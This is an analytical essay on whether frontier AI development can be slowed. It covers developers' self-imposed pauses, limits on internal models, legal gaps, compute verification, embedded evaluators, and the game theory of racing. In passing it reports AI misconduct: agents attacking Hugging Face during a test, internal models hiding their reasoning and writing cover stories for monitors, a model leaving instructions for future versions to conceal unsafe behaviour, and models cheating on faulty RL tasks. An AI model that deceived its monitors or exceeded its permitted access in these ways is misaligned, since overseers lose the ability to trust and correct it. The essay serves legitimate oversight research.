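A developer that sets its own safety condition and judges whether it has been met can change the condition or the judgment. Anthropic's board can revise the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot stop a training run.

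The developers reply that they have in fact stopped work. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused great cost and delay to its research. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's August decision may have been the first time a frontier developer slowed one of its own models over cyber risks. In a post quoted by SmarterX, an AI education company, Altman says he expects "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

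Developers also argue that a flexible promise can still change behaviour. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares such commitments to early versions of a product, which companies release, test and improve. He suggests judging companies more by how often they revise their policies and whether they resolve open questions than by how rigorous the first versions are. He later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so he was defending an approach he went on to use.

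The record of 2026 partly supports the developers. They paused real work without any law requiring it, and some of the pauses lasted weeks while rivals were close. But most of the conditions they set were engineering jobs the company could expect to finish, such as isolating computers or installing monitors. None of the pauses tested whether a company would stay stopped for a year if it couldn't show that its model was safe. Commercial pressure to resume would be strongest then, and an independent judge would matter most. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

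An independent judge would still need reliable tests. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer's incidents. An independent judge relying on the same audits would probably have approved those models too.

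## Can the limits reach models that are never released?

A limit on release doesn't slow a developer that keeps using the model in its own research, so a rule meant to slow development has to apply inside the company. Amodei's November principles would apply there. The laws in force today mostly require companies to report on internal use and give officials little power to stop it.

### How far ahead the internal models are

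*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes two distinctive features of internal use. Staff and other AI systems within the company have privileged access to the model, and the company can use it for valuable tasks of its own, such as automating AI research.

A model can stay unreleased for months. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from February 2026 until June, when it launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. It had announced in early April that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. A rule on release would have required nothing more of Anthropic during those four months. In the autumn, the company finished two new models in less than four months.

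Outsiders sometimes see what an internal model produces without being able to test the model. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and the company warned that the rest could contain errors. A mathematician at Anthropic, helped by a Claude model that the public can't use, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

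That second example comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some want future frontier models to stay inside the companies for good, while others want to stop training new ones. The anonymous sources' description of the models as "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but it is consistent with Kaplan's published scores, in which Anthropic's unreleased November model is well above Fable 5.2.

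If companies never released their best models and sold only the products built with them, a rule on release would not apply to those models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because unreleased models took part in it.

### Where a rule could apply inside a company

The limits could apply as early as the start of a training run, when Amodei's outline would let regulators block it. A large run is relatively easy to detect because it occupies thousands of chips for months.

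But those chips don't sit idle if the run is postponed. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during its own delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Postponing a 50,000-chip run for six weeks would free 2.1 million chip-days, enough for 2,100 experiments that each use 100 chips for ten days. If a few of those experiments lead to better methods, the postponed run will produce a stronger model than the original would have. A rule that counted only pretraining runs would also leave post-training unrestricted.

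A rule could instead start when staff first use a finished model, but use begins gradually. Somebody has to run the model to test it, and companies may then let a few teams work with it before the rest. Anthropic did something like this when it delayed one model's full internal deployment, "limiting its use while we continued testing" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If the rule applied only at full deployment, a company could do a lot of research during the limited stage.

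Exempting tests would leave a bigger gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, not while helping staff with their work. A rule on internal use would have to cover testing, at least by requiring secure test environments.

The waiting periods that Amodei and Anthropic favour apply to a narrower activity, the use of a new model in capability research. This use is the most likely to lead to recursive self-improvement, but it is harder to observe than a training run because whether a task counts depends on its purpose. An engineer might ask the new model to speed up a program that serves customers, then run the same program in training. The new model could also write training examples for a smaller model that the rule doesn't cover.

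Companies can at least filter use by topic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without users knowing, according to it-daily's *AI safety controls become transparent*. This affected people trying to build or analyse language models. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that it slowed scientific progress, and Anthropic acknowledged the problem. A company could openly use a similar filter to keep its own researchers from using a new model during a waiting period. The filter would make mistakes, but an outside evaluator could check its logs.

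Another option is to limit the compute companies spend on research, which would also cover the small experiments. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to this but more "enthusiastic" about blocking models that lack safeguards, because blocking gives companies a reason to build safer technology. According to the 2025 study of past innovations, a cap on the size of each experiment would have to be far below the compute of frontier training runs to matter. A cap on total research compute, such as the five per cent suggested by the AI Futures Project, avoids that problem but depends on honest accounting, since a company could mislabel an experiment as safety research or customer work.

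The last opportunity comes when a company is about to use a new method in a large model. Anthropic says it assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before including them in training, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A law requiring this check would catch the results of small experiments before they reached a frontier model. But regulators would have to know the method existed, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep new methods secret.

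A regulator would probably need controls at several of these points, because a rule on large training runs can prevent a dangerous model from being trained, but only a rule on research use slows the use of existing models to develop their successors.

### The exemption for safety work

Amodei would exempt safety work from the waiting period. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, says the exceptions would likely be narrow ones for alignment, security and safety. Anthropic's own 14-day rule has a similar exemption. Without one, people working on AI safety, including the more than 100 staff Anthropic is now moving to that work, would have to wait to use the company's strongest model.

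Sometimes the same work improves both safety and capability. Suppose a new model finds and repairs reinforcement learning tasks that reward cheating. This is safety work, since faulty tasks teach a model to cheat. But a model trained on sound tasks also learns the skills they are meant to teach, so it becomes more capable. The case is realistic because Anthropic found faults in more than 10 per cent of its tasks in April, and Mathur lists better reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data among measures to improve alignment.

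Security work raises the same difficulty. Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, and Claude is helping to write the replacements. A new model might rewrite the program that coordinates thousands of chips during training, making it harder to hack and also faster. If the new program cut the time for a given run by 10 per cent, the company could fit about 11 per cent more training compute into the same period.

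Where the work ends up is a better test than the engineers' intentions, since the engineers in both cases might care only about safety. Staff could use the new model for safety research immediately, but nothing it produced could go into the next model's training data, tasks or software until the wait was over, so the repaired tasks and the faster program would both be held back. This would delay some safety work, because safety researchers want to improve how the next model is trained. The delay would do little harm with a 14-day wait and much more with a 90-day one.

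A publication requirement could also discourage false labels. The AI Futures Project's suggested compute rule counts safety research only if companies publish it, and a company would hesitate to call a valuable new training method "safety research" if that meant sharing it with rivals. Security work would need different treatment, since publishing the details might help attackers.

Without a test for what qualifies, the exemption could cover almost anything. Kaplan's ratings suggest that Anthropic's models with more pretraining are better aligned, so a company could describe a larger training run as alignment work.

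The exemption is also risky even if everyone applies it honestly, because it lets staff give safety work to a new model when they have studied it least. Amodei himself warns that people may not be able to trust AI systems with alignment research. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. It seems sensible to keep a new model away from the systems that monitor it until the wait is over.

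Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Under a law, the agency that sets the length of the wait could also define the exemption, and embedded evaluators could check how staff apply it.

### What the law covers

| Law or proposal | Does it reach internal use? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through risk plans and reports to the state | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | No |
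| Illinois's SB 315 | Unclear | No, on Amodei's description |
| EU AI Act | Mostly not | It can take a model off the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign | Only if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | It counts as a source of risk | Yes, by blocking deployment |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Yes | Yes, through a judge, in extreme cases |
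| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Yes, including training | Yes |

California's SB 53 addresses internal use in the most detail. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and it must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but officials can't order it to stop training or using a model.

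SB 53 requires companies to follow the plans they publish. If a company promised in its plan to pause under certain conditions, California could fine it for breaking that promise. But the company writes the plan and can revise it if it publishes its reasons, so California can enforce only what companies choose to promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law in most respects. Legislators first passed a version that would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version relies on disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. He supported all three and argued in June that binding rules now had to go further.

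These laws may also miss some important models. According to Hot Air, the California and New York laws both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Hot Air also reproduces a complaint that Anthropic's preferred threshold of 10²⁵ is far too low because today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. But McCandlish has said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶. If his figures include all the operations that the laws count, the 10²⁶ threshold leaves out most of the company's new models, released or not.

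The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to putting a model on the European market. Under its preamble, the duties for general-purpose models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether a model that helps build the next commercial model is "essential" to that product. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market and fine its developer, but these powers do little about a model that the developer uses only at its offices in California.

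Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice accept a broader duty, promising to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) acceptable. This covers development and use inside the company, at least for models intended for the EU market. But the company makes the judgement itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they ended their pauses in 2026.

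### How Anthropic's proposals changed

In its June framework, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk to include danger from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, would give the government power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. Amodei compared this to aviation, where regulators can keep an unsafe aircraft from flying. He wrote about blocking or reversing a model's release, but didn't mention stopping a company from using a model internally.

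The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October covers a model's use as well as its release. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would also forbid every other federal body from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. That could remove powers the government already has. In June, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although Congress had passed no federal AI law.

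Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft would make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much stronger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the companies have disclosed caused damage on the scale the draft describes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the text after the criticism.

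Amodei's November principles would cover more of what happens inside a company than the October draft would. But the draft was written as a bill, while the principles are an outline and, as the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI points out, contain no specific capability thresholds. If Congress passed something like the draft, the government could have less control over internal models than it has now. Whether Anthropic's revised bill matches the November principles on internal use will be better evidence of what the company wants than the essay is.

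Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban on building such systems would apply whether or not a company planned to release them, though someone would still have to define superintelligence.

Ordinary liability law can already apply to unreleased models, because it depends on the harm done and not on whether the model was for sale. If an internal model breaks into another company's systems, the victim can sue the developer for negligence. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting any new law to leave this liability intact. The threat of a lawsuit may make developers more careful, but a court usually acts only after the harm has occurred.

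## How could outsiders check that a limit is being kept?

A very large training run takes so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders could verify its size fairly well. They would find it much harder to check how efficient the training method was or what staff did with the finished model, and would probably need people inside the company for both.

### What outsiders would have to check

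| What they would check | Difficulty | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a declared run | Easy with access to company records | Two separate calculations should give the same answer |
| That the company made no undeclared run | Fairly easy for very large runs, hard for small ones | Large sites are visible, but they also do other work |
| The efficiency of the method | Hard | A better method uses no extra chips or electricity |
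| The date a waiting period started | Easy if it starts with a filing, harder if it starts when training ends | Only the company sees its training end |
| How staff use a model internally | Hard without someone inside | The same request can serve safety or capability research |

Auditors can calculate the size of a declared training run from either the model's specifications or records of hardware use (Heim 2024, *(Training) Compute Thresholds*). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the hardware records show twice as much, the company would need to explain the difference.

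Auditors and companies would first have to agree on which compute to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that no standard exists and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company could therefore honestly report two different totals for the same model.

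The start of a waiting period is easy to verify if the rule is well designed. Under annawang's proposal, the wait starts when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A developer that files late only lengthens its own wait, so it has no reason to lie about the date. The auditor still has to check that staff did not use the model early.

### How long 100,000 chips need for 10²⁶ FLOP

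Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a level of precision often used in training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they average 40 per cent of the rated speed, the sum is:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At 30 per cent of the rated speed, the run would take 39 days. Renting the chips for 29 days at $1.80 an hour each, a price that Heim calls optimistic, would cost about $125 million. The site would draw around 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Outsiders can look for the construction permits, grid connection and large invoices that a project of that size involves.

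If the developer found a method that was three times as efficient, a 29-day run would still use the same chips and electricity and cost the same, so outside observers could not tell that its effective compute had tripled. Auditors would have to estimate the increase by testing the model, and those estimates have large errors. A limit on log-perplexity would capture the gain, but auditors would then have to make companies' scores comparable.

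### Finding the chips

Researchers designed most of the methods below for agreements between governments that don't trust one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the checks in eight such proposals, including a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues from the Oxford Martin School. It divides checking into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure declared chips aren't used for anything forbidden. It considers only whether the checks are technically feasible and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles.

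Seven of the eight proposals include a register of where chips are. New chips would be fairly easy to register because few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with today's supply chain, governments could track every new chip from factory to data centre.

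Chips already sold are harder to find. Using public information, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 per cent) to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched just 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. A register would show who has the chips and perhaps where they are, but not what they compute.

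Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size would need most of a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP but only a month for 10²⁵. Satellites are therefore much better suited to checking a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP than one of 10²⁵.

As methods improve, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to stop the same model, and search for ever smaller sites. At a threefold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall tenfold in about two years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three tasks to fail as thresholds fall. They find that existing proposals give it less attention than monitoring declared chips.

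This matters less for a domestic rule on a few American companies. A regulator could demand their accounts and electricity bills, and would already know where their large data centres are. Heim suggests that cloud companies could also report customers whose total use exceeds a threshold, without seeing any details of the model. This works best when the supplier is independent of the developer, but Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and have invested heavily in it.

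### Checking what the chips did

At a known site, the harder task is checking whether the company has described its work accurately. The same chips can train a frontier model, run small experiments or answer customers' questions, and the site's total electricity use can't show how much went to each.

Under a scheme that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was helping to train. The developer would keep a log of the run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular points. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints on a sample of chips with the log. They would also re-run short stretches of training to see whether the stated data and settings turn one saved copy into the next.

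Inspectors could check the log by re-running only part of the training. If 50 of the log's 1,000 stretches were false, re-running 60 chosen at random would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one false stretch. That would take 6 per cent of the original compute, which for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still occupy 100,000 H100s for almost two days. Because of small rounding differences between chips, the results would rarely match exactly, so inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept.

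A successful check would show that the declared run happened as described, but not that the company made no other runs, so inspectors would also need a list of all its chips. They would have to handle the training data and code, which companies guard closely. Only three of the eight proposals include re-running, and no frontier developer has announced that it lets outsiders do this. Four proposals include a cryptographic version, meant to prove what a company ran without revealing its secrets.

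On-chip reporting also exists mostly as a design. Chips would be built to record their own activity or to need a renewable licence to keep working. Older chips lack the necessary security features, and companies will keep using them for years. Devices that measure a data centre's power and network traffic from outside the chips might cover the older ones, though Koopmanschap and Barten call it an open question whether these devices would work in every case.

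MIRI's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists methods that will be ready in time only if research on them starts early, and warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI systems. That problem has some precedent. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If AI agents run the software that produces the training logs, an auditor has to consider that a log could be false without anyone at the company knowing.

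### Inspectors, employees and courts

On-site inspection is well established in other fields, such as nuclear arms control, where inspectors count the warheads on a deployed missile and confirm that a country has dismantled or converted a weapon. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests similarly structured visits to data centres. Inspectors would check the chips' serial numbers and activity logs, look for tampering, and examine records of large training runs. They could count chips much as they count warheads, but they couldn't tell by looking at a chip whether it had been used to break a limit last month, so they would depend on the logs for anything that happened between visits.

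Employees know things that inspectors wouldn't see, such as whether a team used a new model for capability research during a waiting period. Five of the eight proposals include whistleblower protections. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers, mainly those who work on the most serious safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Breaking a voluntary promise might not count as either, but SB 53 also requires companies to follow the safety plans they publish. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its plan, an employee who reported a breach would probably be protected. Even with these protections, a lack of reports doesn't prove that a company is complying.

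Courts can force companies to hand over documents. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evidence from such a case could show in detail how a company made its decisions, but probably years later. The prospect of disclosure might deter a company from breaking a limit, but the evidence would come too late to enforce a 90-day wait.

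### What embedded evaluators have been allowed to see

Amodei promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, and Altman pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

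In October, METR became the first evaluator to get this kind of access at Anthropic. The table compares its terms, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with those of two evaluators at OpenAI. The OpenAI terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and UA.News.

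| Evaluator | Staff and duration | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | All findings on risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed models and periods, training records, and employees whom OpenAI selects | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
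| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their full reasoning | Nothing about internal-only models |

The other two evaluators at OpenAI have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

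Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the arrangement as a way to honour the White House accord, which he thinks is weaker than the pledge. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the unredacted report.

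Anthropic gives METR better terms than it gives its other evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's analysis of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

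Another problem is having too few inspectors. Large banks have teams of resident government examiners, a comparison that Anthropic uses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company, because six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He is right if they have to review everything, but checking one narrow rule, such as who had access to a new model in its first 14 days, would take far less work.

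None of these evaluators has publicly taken on that task. They are studying alignment, monitoring and dangerous abilities, and the published terms don't mention the size of training runs or the dates of waiting periods. Some restrictions would also make the checking harder. Without access to model architecture, METR can't calculate a run's compute from the model's specifications and would have to rely on hardware records. Interviews would be one of the best ways to learn how staff use a model, but Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

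Outside checks can be useful even when a company redacts evidence. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's separate study of research speed at the company, but METR could say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they are relying on METR's judgement. A yes-or-no finding about a limit would require less trust than an estimate of research speed, because it leaves less room for interpretation.

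### Could anyone confirm Anthropic's delay?

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date for Anthropic's next pretraining run or will see the new one. Satellites and electricity meters can't solve this problem. Anthropic is still running smaller experiments and serving customers, so its chips are probably as busy as before. An auditor would also have to confirm that a run did not happen, which is harder than measuring one that did.

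The claim about the original date may be too strong. METR staff were still at Anthropic in late October, and its embedded team started that month with access to internal systems. They might have seen a training schedule, but neither METR nor Anthropic has said so.

A company could let an outside evaluator verify its next delay with little effort. Before announcing the delay, the company would show the evaluator the planned start date and the chips set aside for the run. The evaluator would later publish one sentence saying whether the run began when the company said it did. For the 14-day wait, the company could restrict the new model to named safety staff and let the evaluator read the access log. The evaluator would still have to judge whether the staff's work was safety research, but could at least rule out use by anyone else.

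Neither step requires new technology or the publication of trade secrets, but both require the right to publish. Transluce's terms with OpenAI might not allow even the one sentence, because it would concern a model that nobody outside the company can use.

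## Would companies keep to a limit while rivals press ahead?

Even if outsiders could check a limit perfectly, companies would need a reason to keep to it. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and its lead to a less careful rival. Companies held back in 2026, but only briefly. A lasting limit would probably need a law, partly because competitors who agree on a limit among themselves risk breaking American antitrust law.

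### When racing pays

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. If they make the same choice, they split the market and earn 12 points each. If only one races, it earns 18 and the other earns 4. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, so each company that races lowers both companies' results by 4 points. These numbers are invented. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

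| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 12, 12 | 0, 14 |
| A races | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

A earns more by racing whether B slows down (14 points instead of 12) or races (4 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and earn 4 points each, when they could have earned 12 each by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI industry in July in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

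The answer changes if the companies expect a disaster to hurt them more. The next table varies only that cost and gives A's result.

| Cost to each company for every company that races | Both slow | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 4 | Race, whatever B does |
| 7 | 12 | 11 | −3 | −2 | Do the same as B |
| 9 | 12 | 9 | −5 | −6 | Slow, whatever B does |

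At a cost of 7, each company wants to slow down if it is sure the other will, and to race if it isn't, which makes this an assurance game. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above 50 per cent. Good monitoring might therefore be enough to end the race without penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring alone would not be enough, because each company would gain by racing even if it knew the other was slowing down.

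Companies probably underestimate how much harm a disaster would do. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that most of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. A developer that counts only its own losses could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if society would gain enormously from slowing down.

Real rivals also don't start from the same position. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the prize for winning and the harm from losing control. Both may pause, both may race, each may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. In the last case, the follower stops only when it becomes more afraid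 of a catastrophe. A bigger prize leaves fewer situations in which any agreement makes sense.

### Detection and penalties

Penalties can get companies out of a prisoner's dilemma. A company that cares only about money complies when:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

If breaking a 90-day wait would earn a company $2 billion and inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed $8 billion to deter the breach. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which at that detection rate would deter only breaches worth less than $250,000. Anthropic's June framework would base fines on worldwide revenue, which would bring them closer to what a company could gain from a breach.

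Penalties have to be even larger if the rule doesn't cover every rival. In the first table, A gains 2 points by racing when B slows down, but 4 points when B is racing.

Companies also compete again with every new model, so fear of retaliation could restrain them. Suppose each company slows down as long as the other does, and races permanently once the other breaches the limit. In the first table, a company that cheats gains 2 points once and loses 8 points in every later round. Both companies should keep slowing down if there is always at least a 20 per cent chance of another round on the same terms. The threat of retaliation only works if a company notices a breach before its rival has a decisive lead. Recursive self-improvement makes that harder, because a lead of a few months could grow instead of closing.

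### What slowing down cost in 2026

The companies describe what they lost through restraint but give no figures. Anthropic probably lost a lead by holding back Mythos, and Amodei says in his November essay that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". OpenAI also reports great cost and delay. Both companies have an interest in making these losses look large.

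Anthropic's sacrifice evidently didn't make it lose the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described the company as winning, with two profitable quarters in a row. That was in September, three months after Anthropic launched a public Mythos-class model.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for postponing its next pretraining run either. WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay. That was only 11 days after the company went public, and one day's trading can't isolate the effect of one announcement. Investors also already knew about part of the delay from the October prospectus. Still, the rise counts against the idea that markets force every company to move as fast as possible.

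Customers may not much mind slower progress in frontier models. An opinion article in The National argues that most businesses are far from making full use of the AI they already have. It cites research that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours in August 2025, and that few firms use AI agents in any given part of their business. This suggests that an industry-wide slowdown would do businesses little harm. But a company that slowed down alone could lose customers to a rival with a better model.

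Rivals didn't clearly exploit each other's pauses, but those pauses were short, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's overlapped in August. On 12 September Amodei called for an industry slowdown, but Anthropic kept training and releasing models that autumn before postponing its next run. This is consistent with a company wanting to slow down but doubting that others would.

Other companies saw less need to coordinate. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. In terms of the second table, he thinks racing mainly harms the company that races. That may be true when a chatbot misbehaves in front of customers, but it is less convincing when an internal model attacks someone else's computers.

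Siegler noted in August that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had publicly said they were content to let others lead at the frontier. Each company has large investments in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can profit without winning the race. Siegler also lists less flattering explanations for the leaders' caution, including runaway spending and a shortage of computing power. If those were the real reasons, the pauses are little evidence of whether a company would accept a limit that hurt its business.

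### Promises that depend on others

A company can reduce the risk of being left behind by promising to slow down only if others do. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead). OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

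A promise to keep to a limit if rivals do can work in an assurance game, where each company is willing to comply as long as it is confident the others will. But a company planning to cheat would make the same promise, since it gains most when its rivals slow down. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

Amodei relies partly on a more optimistic mechanism, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. If he is right, caution helps a company recruit, which reduces the advantage of racing.

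Altman matched Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators almost immediately, but OpenAI then gave its evaluators weaker terms. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, and he considers its "top" badly inadequate. Amodei admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

Shared standards would place the same requirements on every company. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks by mid-September. Bloomberg's account, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, suggests that the talks were about cooperating on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down.

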